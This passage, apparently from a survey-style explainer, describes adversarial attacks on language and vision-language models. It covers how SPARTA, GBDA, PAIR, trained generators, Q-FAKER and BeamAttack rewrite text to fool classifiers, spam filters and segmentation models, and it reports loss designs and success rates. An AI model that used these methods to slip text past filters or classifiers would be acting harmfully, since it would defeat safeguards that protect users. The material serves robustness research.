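where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take the code with A = 1.7. Making it 1.2 times as likely raises its term to 2.04, and making it 1.4 times as likely raises it no further. This stops one lucky draw from dragging the whole cloud towards it.

The anchor is a penalty on the distance between the centre and the original code:

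50,000 · ‖μ − c₀‖²

Moving the centre by 0.01 adds 5 to the loss, and moving it by 0.02 adds 20. The reward has no term for grammar or meaning, so only this penalty and SONAR's decoder protect them during the search.

### Results on six image models

Zinkovich and colleagues attacked four checkpoints of LISA, the first and most widely used model for this task, and one each of its successors, LISA++ and GSVA. They took 300 samples each from ReasonSeg, the standard benchmark, and LLM-Seg40K, a larger dataset that was built with ChatGPT and has queries averaging 15.2 words.

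The experiments compared SPARTA with three other attacks. GBDA has access to the target's gradients and uses the Gumbel-softmax to choose replacement tokens, with loss terms for fluency and similarity. In plain rewriting, the language model Qwen3-32B paraphrases the query once. PAIR, originally designed to get round chatbots' safety training, has the same model rewrite the query ten times, with the latest IoU as feedback each time.

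An attack succeeds here if it finds a rewrite that lowers the IoU by at least 10% of its original value and that an automatic judge accepts as a paraphrase. Each cell gives the success rate in percent on LLM-Seg40K and then on ReasonSeg:

| Target | GBDA | Plain rewriting | PAIR | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 8.4 / 12.6 | 25.1 / 24.9 | 22.5 / 23.4 | 42.4 / 40.8 |
| LISA-explanatory 7B | 7.5 / 5.8 | 21.0 / 24.1 | 25.5 / 23.2 | 42.5 / 26.9 |
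| LISA 13B | 4.5 / 4.9 | 18.8 / 17.0 | 21.0 / 23.5 | 38.4 / 33.3 |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 6.2 / 6.7 | 18.5 / 18.8 | 21.8 / 19.9 | 40.8 / 32.8 |
| LISA++ 7B | 1.7 / 5.4 | 19.7 / 16.6 | 14.0 / 31.8 | 23.9 / 23.1 |
| GSVA 13B | 4.6 / 14.4 | 23.1 / 23.0 | 29.5 / 25.4 | 44.5 / 37.0 |

SPARTA did best against every target on LLM-Seg40K, often by a wide margin. On ReasonSeg, PAIR did clearly better against LISA++, by 31.8% to 23.1%. PAIR also did slightly better against LISA-explanatory 7B on a different measure, the success rate averaged over all sizes of IoU drop (14.6 to 14.0). Against that model, SPARTA caused more small drops in quality but fewer large ones.

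GBDA came last in every comparison, even though it was the only attack that used gradients. Its loss includes terms that keep the text fluent and similar to the original, but it can only replace tokens, not add or remove them, so it can produce few valid paraphrases.

Some of SPARTA's lead must come from having more attempts. It sends 32 × 100 = 3,200 queries to the target for each original, while PAIR makes ten rewrites and plain rewriting makes one. SPARTA also saves up to 100 different sentences, and the evaluation keeps the valid one that does the most damage. Since a single plain rewrite did nearly as well as PAIR's ten on LLM-Seg40K, it's hard to say how a language model would do with thousands of attempts.

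The attacks also seem to exploit different weaknesses. When Zinkovich and colleagues took the best valid rewrite from any of the four attacks, the success rate against LISA 7B on ReasonSeg rose from 40.8% for SPARTA alone to 68.7%.

The SPARTA paper acknowledges that some of SPARTA's paraphrases may seem unnatural to people and attributes this to the limits of current text autoencoders. According to the paper, neither SPARTA nor the other attacks can guarantee a valid paraphrase, so the judge checks the sentences after the search.

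### What each anchor controls

The anchors in NUTS and SPARTA act on different things and at different times:

| Anchor | What it limits | When it acts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (NUTS) | Distance of the noise vector from a random start | At every step, as a hard limit | Anything inside the ball |
| Squared-distance penalty (SPARTA) | Distance of the cloud's centre from the original's code | At every update, as a cost | Any distance, if the reward is worth it; also the cloud's spread |
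| Reranking (NUTS) | GPT-2 loss of the finished trigger | Once, at the end | The search itself |

Staying inside the ball can help only with fluency, not meaning, because the ball surrounds a random vector that doesn't represent any particular sentence. SPARTA's penalty can also help preserve meaning, because it pulls the search towards the code of the original query.

The ball is a hard limit that stops every search at the same distance, even when an attack is going well. Under a penalty, the centre can keep moving for as long as the extra damage outweighs the added penalty, so it may travel furthest on the queries where the target is weakest. The most successful attacks could therefore be the ones whose wording has drifted most.

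Reranking is the only one of the three methods that evaluates the text, but it comes last. If all 256 candidates are ungrammatical, it can only choose the least bad one.

An attacker can also include the language model's score in the search itself. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wallace and colleagues' word-by-word search, subtracting 0.00005 times the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity from the quantity being maximised. It also keeps only words that fit common patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The method cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%, but it doesn't ensure that a review's correct label stays the same. One of its triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is grammatical, but anyone who read it in front of a review might well agree with the classifier that the review is negative.

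Latent distance is also an imperfect measure of difference in meaning, because it reflects whatever the autoencoder found useful for rebuilding text. In SONAR, one coordinate of the code has a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length. Zinkovich and colleagues point out that sentences of different lengths may therefore look less similar than their meanings are. SPARTA's penalty increases for a shorter wording even when the meaning is the same. Swapping "left" for "right" in a query leaves the length unchanged and may add very little to the penalty, although it directs the target to a different object.

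Distance is an even worse predictor of grammaticality, because text latent spaces have holes. If grammatical and ungrammatical sentences lie at the same distance, no radius or penalty weight can separate them.

Zinkovich and colleagues suggest building validity checks into generation. SPARTA could do this without extra queries to the target by adding a paraphrase judge's score to the reward. But the search would then exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's, so someone would still need to check the resulting sentences separately.

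## Can a generator be trained to write adversarial text directly?

An attacker can train the generator itself to write adversarial text instead of searching through a fixed one. But training a text generator against any critic is hard, and a generator that learns to get the attacker's intended answer from the target often does so by writing text for which that answer is correct.

### A chosen word passes no gradient

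A generator that always picks the most likely word changes its output only when a different word becomes the most likely, as when "slow" becomes more likely than "dull". Between these changes, the critic's score stays constant, so the gradient is zero.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced the Gumbel-Softmax to get round this. NUTS uses a similar weighted blend of words to get its gradient. The temperature τ sets how close the blend comes to a single word. With only two words, let m be the lead of one over the other, measured in log-probability plus random noise. The leader's weight is then w = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/τ)), and its gradient with respect to m is w(1 − w)/τ:

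| Lead m | Weight at τ = 1 | Gradient at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 | Gradient at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

At τ = 1 the gradient is steady, but the target receives a blend of about three-quarters "dull" and one-quarter "slow", which can't be typed as text. At τ = 0.1 the blend is almost a real word, but the gradient is close to zero except near a tie, where it is large. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes the problem as a gradient that is unbiased for blends but biased for real words.

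In Jang and colleagues' "straight-through" version, the target receives a real word, as it does in NUTS, but the trade-off remains. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature still makes the gradient less biased but noisier.

### One reward for a whole text

Policy gradients avoid blends altogether. The generator writes a complete text, receives a reward r, and updates its weights in the direction

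(r − b) · Σ ∇ log p(word i | earlier words)

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. This method, called REINFORCE, needs no gradient from the target, so it works on a black box that returns confidence scores. With a suitable baseline it is also right on average.

REINFORCE's updates are noisy. If a twenty-word review gets a reward of 0.9 when the average is 0.5, the update makes all twenty words more likely, although perhaps only one of them caused the target model's mistake. The effects on the other nineteen cancel out only over many samples. Jang and colleagues compared REINFORCE with the Gumbel-Softmax on a VAE that encoded handwritten digits as discrete codes, which are like words in that respect. The final loss was 110.6 with REINFORCE and 101.5 with the Gumbel-Softmax.

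*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) used REINFORCE to train a generator to rewrite spam to get it past a filter. The reward combined the filter's confidence that a message was not spam with the similarity between the codes of the old and new messages. Some early rewrites were sensible, such as changing "Why pay more? get free life insurance quotes" to "why pay us? get your online insurance quotes". That change raised the filter's "not spam" probability thirteenfold, but only from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

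The filter's examples of ordinary email came from the energy company Enron. Later in training, the generator began to string together typical Enron words, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda", which was an easier way to earn reward. The filter was so confident that these strings were ordinary email that the reward outweighed the penalty for changing the meaning. Every run then collapsed into repetitive text within one to four passes through the training data.

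### Why text GANs lost to ordinary language models

Collapse is a common failure of GANs. A discriminator usually evaluates one text at a time, so a generator that keeps producing the same convincing sentence can score well until the discriminator learns to reject that sentence.

Early work on text GANs often missed this because it measured only quality. Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, measured diversity too, and compared text GANs with an ordinary language model trained by maximum likelihood, which means making the real next word as probable as possible. They also varied the temperature at which each model samples its words, since a lower temperature gives more predictable and less varied text. Some of their results on news, with overlap measured by BLEU on phrases of up to five words:

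| Source of text | Overlap with real news (higher is better) | Overlap among its own texts (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's texts were more varied but much lower in quality. Across the whole range of temperatures, Caccia and colleagues found that no GAN offered a better combination of quality and diversity than the ordinary model, even though they gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the ordinary model a sixth as many.

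Their GAN started as a language model trained by maximum likelihood, and its diversity dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. The best versions had long pretraining and very small steps in the adversarial phase, so adversarial training changed them least.

Caccia and colleagues also showed that a quality score can be very misleading. On artificial data from a known source, an ordinary model at a temperature near zero scored better than LeakGAN (4.58 against 7.04, where lower is better), even though at that temperature it writes the same sequence again and again.

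*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably, and its GAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure. But researchers moved on to large language models, which they train by maximum likelihood on huge amounts of text and then fine-tune for a particular purpose.

Discriminators are still used as a source of reward during fine-tuning. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use one language model as both generator and discriminator. It writes new examples in the style of real ones, and the probability it gives to the word "Real" serves as the discriminator's score. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the discriminator's score counts only if a separate verifier has accepted the output, and the discriminator keeps training on old outputs as well as new ones so that the generator can't return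 to earlier tricks. *RADAR* (2026) gives the generator written feedback from a fake-news detector instead of a numerical reward.

### A VAE trained to attack

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, combined a VAE, a GAN and an attack. Their generator is a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a code and also a vector for the class the text should belong to, such as "positive review". The aim is a review that people find positive and the target calls negative. The generator minimises a sum of three terms:

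L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σ L_disc

- L_VAE is the usual VAE loss, reconstruction plus the KL penalty.
- L_adv is −log f(t | x′), where x′ is the generated text and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. It is small when the target is confidently wrong.
- L_disc comes from a set of discriminators, one per class. The discriminator for positive reviews learns to tell real positive reviews from generated ones that are meant to be positive, and the generator tries to make them indistinguishable.

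The weight φ sets how heavily the loss penalizes failing to fool the target. Suppose a change to a text raises the target's probability for the wrong label from 10% to 90%. With φ = 5, this lowers the loss by 5 × log 9, or about 11. Under the formula as written, the change still reduces the total loss even if it makes the original text up to 59,000 times (9⁵) less probable, provided the other terms stay the same.

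Training goes as follows:

1. Train the VAE on labelled reviews, without any attack.
2. Train the target, a convolutional network called TextCNN, and freeze its weights.
3. Have the VAE generate a batch of texts for each class.
4. Update the discriminators on real and generated texts.
5. Update the generator with the full loss, and return to step 3 until training settles.

Both the target and the discriminators receive Gumbel-Softmax blends so gradients can reach the generator. The attacker therefore needs the target's weights during training, but needs no access to the target afterwards.

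Given a review, the trained generator encodes the text and decodes the resulting vector along with the review's true class. It can also write from scratch by decoding a random Gaussian vector with any class the attacker chooses, so the supply of original texts doesn't limit how many adversarial texts it can produce.

Ren and colleagues tested the generator on single-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and longer ones from IMDB. When rewriting existing reviews, it succeeded 87.1% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% on IMDB. TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or swaps in synonyms, succeeded 85.1% and 90.5% of the time. The generator took 0.014 seconds per text and TextBugger took 0.05. But training the generator took about an hour on Rotten Tomatoes, so it saves time overall only after about 100,000 texts.

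Ren and colleagues call the rewrites fluent, but one of their own examples changes "saw the movie" to "read this movie".

### Turning up the attack weight

Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts from scratch at each of several values of φ. With φ = 0, the generator is a plain VAE, and its texts fooled the target 10.3% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. As φ rose, so did both the success rate and the perplexity. Ren and colleagues suggest that the attack term distorts the text.

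Even the 10.3% success rate may overstate how often the attack fools the target. A text generated from scratch has no original label, so an attack counts as successful whenever the target's prediction differs from the class the attacker requested. This includes cases where a plain VAE produces a negative review instead of the requested positive one and the target correctly classifies it as negative.

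The perplexities need correcting because Ren and colleagues' formula takes the average negative log-probability per word and leaves out the exponential. A reported value of 2.79 therefore corresponds to a perplexity of e^2.79 ≈ 16, and 7.32 to about 1,500.

### The shortcut

Those two values come from a test of what the discriminators contribute:

| Reviews | Discriminators | Success rate | Reported "perplexity" | Perplexity with the exponential | Validity |
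|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 16 | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 1,500 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 18 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 1,650 | 12% |

The discriminators slightly lower the attack's success rate, but without them only about one text in seven is a real adversarial text.

Ren and colleagues explain that when a generator has to write a positive review that the target classifier labels negative, the easiest way is to add a few words such as "bad". People would then also call the review negative, so the generator is rewarded even though the target has classified the review correctly. A good classifier makes this shortcut more attractive because it reliably labels negative reviews as negative.

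Discriminators discourage the shortcut, because real positive reviews seldom call a film bad. But this protection is limited by the discriminator's accuracy, because training pushes the generator toward texts on which the discriminator and the target disagree, and sometimes the discriminator is wrong.

Ren and colleagues count a generated text as valid only if people assign it the requested class and the target assigns it another. A text that fails to fool the target is therefore invalid however well written it is. This caps the plain VAE's validity at about its success rate, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it writes. The researchers judged 100 randomly chosen texts per setting. If these came from all the generated texts, then 75 / 90.2 = 83% of the successful attacks on Rotten Tomatoes kept the requested label with discriminators, compared with 15 / 94.1 = 16% without them.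 If they came only from successful attacks, the shares are 75% and 15%. The discriminators make a large difference in both cases.

### Other ways to lose the label

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to attack a classifier of Yelp reviews, again with the Gumbel-Softmax. At first the attack worked only on negative reviews. The classifier's accuracy fell to 28.4% on those but stayed at 99.8% on positive ones, perhaps because adding positive words to every review was the easiest strategy for the generator to learn.

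When forced to attack both classes equally, the generator mostly made the sentiment unclear instead of reversing it. In a small sample of the new texts, two annotators agreed with the original label for only 12%, saw the opposite sentiment in 8%, and couldn't tell in the remaining 80%.

Three changes raised the agreement:

- Aiming for a 60% probability of the wrong label instead of 100%, so that the generator had less reason to overdo the change, raised it to 46%.
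- Using word vectors that keep opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" apart raised it to 64%.
- Copying most of the original and rewriting only the words that mattered most to a classifier raised it to 68%.

The target's accuracy stayed between 74% and 78% throughout, so the improvement didn't come from a weaker attack.

A pretrained paraphraser gives the attacker a better starting point. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one with REINFORCE in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. A paraphrase received no reward unless it passed automatic checks on contradiction, similarity, grammar and length. Training also penalized the model for drifting from the original paraphraser.

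On financial news, their best run found at least one successful attack among 48 paraphrases for 88.1% of the sentences, compared with 11.3% before fine-tuning. In a small human check, however, only 59% of its attacks kept the correct label, while all of the original paraphraser's did. Multiplying 88.1% by 59% gives a rough estimate of 52% for genuine successes, which is still more than four times the original rate.

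Roth and colleagues list the tricks their model used during training. Given a review of a film that "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", it dropped "fails to", cut the sentence short, stripped out the grammar or added phone numbers. They had to add two checks by hand to stop tricks that the other checks missed. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) builds a related check into the reward, which falls if the paraphrase and the original don't imply each other.

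### Limiting what the generator may change

Another approach is to let the generator change only things that shouldn't affect the label. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) rewrites an Amazon review so that it seems to be about a different kind of product, since a review can be positive whether it is about a knife or a phone case.

The generator first learns to copy reviews, then to change their product category, using gradients from a separate category classifier passed back through the Gumbel-Softmax. The attacker then tries each of the other nine categories and keeps the version that most increases the target's error. The target is used only to choose among these nine versions, so training does not reward the generator for learning the shortcut.

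One successful rewrite turned a review of an "amazing knife" into one of an "amazing case", used with an iPhone, and the target model's prediction changed from positive to negative. Other rewrites are less convincing. A complaint that a book was "lacking in good directions" became "covered in good directions", which the target classified as positive, arguably correctly. Wang and colleagues assume that the label stays the same when the category changes, but the decoder is not constrained to change only the category.

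CAT-Gen's texts had a perplexity of 729.5 under one language model, compared with 1,853.7 for TextFooler's. Under another model, TextFooler did slightly better, with 336.7 compared with CAT-Gen's 358.9. CAT-Gen's training was unstable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Gumbel-Softmax, whose temperature they had to tune carefully.

Q-FAKER keeps the language model's weights fixed. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, start with GPT-2 and train only a small layer on top, with about 1,000 weights, to do the same task as the target. This stand-in learns from a different dataset, and the attack never queries the real target. It keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new word, it nudges GPT-2's internal values ten times in the direction that increases the stand-in's error. It then draws the word from a mixture of the original and nudged distributions:

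p(original)^0.03 · p(nudged)^0.97

Na, Choi and Lee include the original distribution to protect fluency, but give it a weight of only 0.03. If unmodified GPT-2 assigns one word 100,000 times the probability of another, this term favors the first word by a factor of only 100,000^0.03 ≈ 1.4. Most of the fluency probably comes from keeping GPT-2's parameters fixed and the nudges small.

With one attempt per text, Q-FAKER fooled BERT on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. Most of the rival attacks did worse, even with ten queries each. On Amazon reviews, Q-FAKER's texts had a perplexity of 26, compared with 94 for CT-GAT, a trained generator with 406 million parameters.

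Four human judges identified the correct label almost as often in Q-FAKER's texts as in the originals, at 82% to 84% on one dataset and 94% to 97% on another. However, the texts can lose some of the original content, because the new second half doesn't have to repeat what the old one said. Na and colleagues found that keeping less than half of the original raised the success rate but sharply reduced the similarity.

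### Does training on the attacks help?

A generator that writes unlimited adversarial texts could supply training data for a more robust classifier. Ren and colleagues added 4,000 generated texts to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and 8,000 to IMDB's, and tested the retrained classifiers on other texts from the same generator. Accuracy on these texts rose from zero to above 90%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady.

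That score is suspiciously high. If the test attacks resembled those in the discriminator test, people would reject the requested label for roughly a fifth to a quarter of them, so a classifier whose labels matched people's would score about 75% to 80%. One that scores above 90% has learned to give some texts labels that people would call wrong, presumably because it recognises the generator's style.

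CAT-Gen's experiments include the comparison that Ren and colleagues' lack. Wang and colleagues collected attacks that had fooled a classifier every time, retrained the classifier on different data, and measured its accuracy on clean reviews and on held-out attacks:

| Training data | Clean reviews | TextFooler's attacks | Alzantot and colleagues' attacks | CAT-Gen's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
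| Original reviews only | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| With TextFooler's attacks | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| With Alzantot and colleagues' attacks | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| With CAT-Gen's attacks | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on CAT-Gen's attacks almost eliminated errors on those attacks but barely helped against the other two kinds. Retraining on the original reviews alone (top row) raised accuracy from zero to between 49% and 85%. Some of the improvement that Ren and colleagues report may likewise have come from retraining itself, not from the adversarial texts.

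These tests reuse old attacks, but a real attacker could aim new ones at the retrained classifier. Xu, Zhong and colleagues generated new attacks against a classifier trained alongside their generator. Its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 90.0% under their own attack, and from 75.3% to 97.1% under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word swaps. Under TextFooler, it rose only from 73.6% to 76.5%.

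## Why does a stronger attack tend to cost grammaticality?

Suppose an attacker gives every candidate text x′ three scores: A(x′) for how strongly it fools the target, F(x′) for fluency, and M(x′) for how well it keeps the meaning of the source. The attacker rejects any text with fluency below a or meaning below b, and takes the strongest of the rest:

best(a, b) = max A(x′), over all x′ with F(x′) ≥ a and M(x′) ≥ b

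Raising a or b can only remove candidates, so it can't make the best remaining attack stronger. Because this holds for every attack on every model, we learn little from it. If the strongest text is already fluent, requiring fluency doesn't weaken the attack. We need experiments to find out how much a given standard of grammar weakens an attack.

The rule also concerns the best text that exists, which a real search may never find. A constraint can even help the search by keeping it away from useless candidates.

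### A worked example

In this example, the target correctly labels the review "The plot is slow and the acting is terrible" as negative. The scores below are invented. Strength is the probability the target gives to "positive". One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one.

| Candidate | Strength | Fluency | Meaning | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
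| The plot is slow and the acting is awful | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| The plot crawls and the acting is dire | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| The plot is unhurried and the acting is dire | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes, by "crawls" |
| The plot is slow and the acting are horrifying | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | No |
| The plot takes its time and the acting is raw | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No |
| The plot unhurried is and raw acting | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Yes, by "takes its time" |
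| Plot slow wonder the acting horrifying | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |

If an attack must have a meaning score of at least 0.8, it can reach a strength of 0.70 with bad grammar ("the acting are") but only 0.55 with good grammar, a drop of 0.15. If a meaning score of 0.4 is enough, the drop is only 0.10, because "takes its time" is grammatical and nearly as strong as the word salad at the bottom.

Now suppose a better search finds "The plot drags and the cast should be ashamed", with scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. It beats every candidate except the first, which is closer in meaning, and the last, which is slightly stronger. At a meaning score of 0.8, requiring fluency no longer weakens the attack. The target hasn't changed, so the earlier loss of strength came from the search.

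*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) treats attack strength and imperceptibility as separate objectives in this way. Some attacks add everything up with fixed weights instead, which can have odd effects. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, attack translation systems by minimising

attack loss + α · similarity loss + β · language-model loss

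with α = 20 and β = 1.8. One might expect a larger β, which puts more weight on fluency, to weaken the attack. In their tests it raised the success rate and made the adversaries less similar to the originals.

The algebra allows this. Let x₁ be the text with the highest value of A + αM + βF, and x₂ the winner under a larger weight β′. Each wins under its own weights:

A(x₁) + αM(x₁) + βF(x₁) ≥ A(x₂) + αM(x₂) + βF(x₂)

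A(x₂) + αM(x₂) + β′F(x₂) ≥ A(x₁) + αM(x₁) + β′F(x₁)

Adding the two lines leaves (β′ − β) · (F(x₂) − F(x₁)) ≥ 0, so fluency can't fall. The sum A + αM can't rise, but A alone can rise if M falls far enough, in which case the attacker gives up meaning for fluency.

### Four causes, and how to tell them apart

At least four things can make grammar expensive, and a different experiment detects each:

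| Cause | Experiment | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Few fluent texts near the source fool an accurate target | Keep the generator and search, and change the target | The text gets worse as the target gets better |
| A long search leaves the region the generator learned | Move equally far in random directions, ignoring the target | The text gets just as bad |
| The search exploits flaws that its loss does not penalise | Grade the text with a measure the search never used | The text does well on the loss and badly on the new measure |
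| The generator writes poorly | Let it write without any attack | The text is already bad |

A small calculation shows why fluent adversaries become scarce. Suppose a sentence has 20 fluent neighbours with the same correct label, and the target gets each of them wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fools it is

1 − (1 − e)^20

This chance is 88% for a target that errs 10% of the time and 18% for one that errs 1% of the time. The true chances are probably lower because real neighbours are not independent, and a model that gets one paraphrase right will usually get the next one right too. Once the search has tried all the fluent neighbours, it has to accept worse text or look further from the original. The pilot study by Zhao, Dua and Singh fits this pattern, because readers gave lower marks to adversaries against the more accurate classifier.

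Some of the evidence on long searches comes from *TransFool*, although it moves word embeddings instead of sentence codes. Larger steps raised its success rate, lowered similarity and raised perplexity. Letting the search stop earlier, after less damage to the translation, had the opposite effects. The weights of a generator trained against a target can also drift. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* therefore keeps a copy of the original paraphraser, which receives no reward from the attack, as a reference to limit how far the trained one drifts.

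Removing a penalty shows which flaws it was suppressing. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), which introduced GBDA, the gradient attack that SPARTA outperformed, reports that without the fluency term GBDA's texts tend to contain nonsense words. The discriminators in Ren and colleagues' generator similarly helped preserve labels. Adding penalties creates another problem, because they compete with one another. *LBA* starts with equal weights on four quality terms. Moving weight to the last two cut perplexity from 228 to 189 but raised the share of words changed from 14.2% to 15.5%. Another set of weights improved both measures, to 207 and 12.4%, so the equal weights were a poor choice.

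*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) reports more fluent and grammatical text than any of the other attacks it tests. It attributes this to a language-model decoder fine-tuned on clean data, which keeps the output close to ordinary text while the search varies the sentence's structure.

### BeamAttack and harder targets

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, edit words instead of searching a latent space, so their work tests whether the same causes operate elsewhere. The attack works as follows:

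1. Rank the words of the text by how much each one affects the target's answer.
2. Have a masked language model suggest replacements for an important word. Deleting the word or leaving it alone are also options.
3. Send every new version to the target and keep the k versions that lower the probability of the correct label most. This set of survivors is the beam.
4. Repeat until there are enough successes, usually ten, and return the one most similar to the original.

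Similarity plays no part until the last step. Before that, fluency depends entirely on the masked language model's suggestions.

They attacked three classifiers on five misinformation tasks. One was an ordinary BERT, and another was a RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) that had already trained on adversarial examples. They also report results for BERT-ATTACK, an older word-swapping attack, and its success rate gives an independent idea of how hard each classifier is to fool. Each cell gives the result for BERT and then for RoBERTa:

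| Task | BERT-ATTACK's success | BeamAttack's success | Similarity of BeamAttack's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% → 32% | 98% → 97% | 0.77 → 0.55 |
| News credibility | 96% → 67% | 100% → 100% | 0.86 → 0.72 |
| COVID-19 claims | 74% → 68% | 98% → 100% | 0.78 → 0.72 |
| Rumours | 44% → 41% | 80% → 87% | 0.80 → 0.69 |
| Fact-checking | 77% → 79% | 100% → 100% | 0.83 → 0.84 |

On the tasks where RoBERTa was much harder for the older attack to fool, BeamAttack still succeeded almost every time, but its texts were much less similar to the originals. On fact-checking, where RoBERTa was no harder to fool, similarity didn't fall. The propaganda row is the most informative because the attack used identical settings against both classifiers. Only the target changed, so the comparison tests the scarcity explanation. However, these scores measure similarity, and a text can differ from its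 source and still be grammatical.

BeamAttack's output shows how text can degrade when a search optimizes only for fooling the target. Among 6,503 successful adversarial texts, the attack inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, apparently because these words sway the classifiers. It changed a statement that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to say that it "stopped being pants", which is grammatical but absurd. People who judged a sample of the output found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of that sample came from attacks on RoBERTa for fact-checking, yet the automatic similarity score for that combination was 0.84.

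Fazla and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off, which the user controls through the settings: robust models need stronger settings, and these raise success while lowering quality. Their own test of the beam size points the other way. On 30 propaganda texts, with RoBERTa as the target, they widened the beam and let it consider correspondingly more replacements per word:

| Beam size | Queries per text | Success | Similarity |
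|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 60 | 7,152 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 100% | 0.63 |

Apart from a small dip at 20, more searching produced texts that were closer to the original and at least as successful. The two findings are compatible. Hard targets get both the strong settings and the bad texts, so the settings seem to cause the bad texts when one compares across targets. For a single target, a wider beam gives more successful texts to choose from. But the test used only thirty texts and didn't measure grammar, so Fazla and colleagues may still be right that a wide beam lets in more incoherent words.

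### Making text hard to translate

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) drops one of the three demands, that a new sentence keep the old one's meaning, because its goal is to produce harder test sentences for translation systems. The search is free to change what a sentence is about, so any loss of grammaticality must come from making the sentence harder to translate.

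Their method starts from a real sentence and replaces one token at a time, keeping a beam of 50 versions. The loss is

D + 20 · (grammar loss) + 50 · (distance from the beam's average)

D is the output of Sentinel, a model that predicts how well a text will translate by looking only at the source text, so a low D indicates a text that is hard to translate. The grammar loss comes from a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English. The last term keeps the 50 versions close together.

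ATO has two variants. ATO-Direct can only swap whole words, and returns the version with the lowest perplexity under the language model Qwen 2.5-72B. ATO-TwoPhase also allows word fragments. Its first phase uses the loss above, and its second takes 40 more steps that optimize only for lower perplexity under Qwen.

One example began as a news item about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report. By the end of the first phase it read "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned this into a grammatical sentence, "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The grammar loss was active throughout the first phase but didn't prevent the nonsense, perhaps because the grammar classifier wasn't trained on anything like "frontd its maya".

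For comparison, they had one model paraphrase the sentences and asked Qwen to swap two words to make each sentence harder. They measured translation quality with xCOMET, an automatic score that plays no part in the search, averaged over five languages and three translation systems. People rated a smaller set of 25 sentences, in all five versions, from 1 to 5:

| Text | Perplexity | xCOMET (lower = harder) | Grammar, rated by people | Plausibility, rated by people | Translation, rated by people |
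|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62.4 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words swapped by Qwen | 119.4 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase is a clear example of a search that exploits its loss. Its sentences have slightly lower perplexity than the originals, but people rated their grammar worst. ATO-Direct's sentences have more than three times the perplexity, yet people rated their grammar higher. The sentence about Marta is therefore much better than a typical result.

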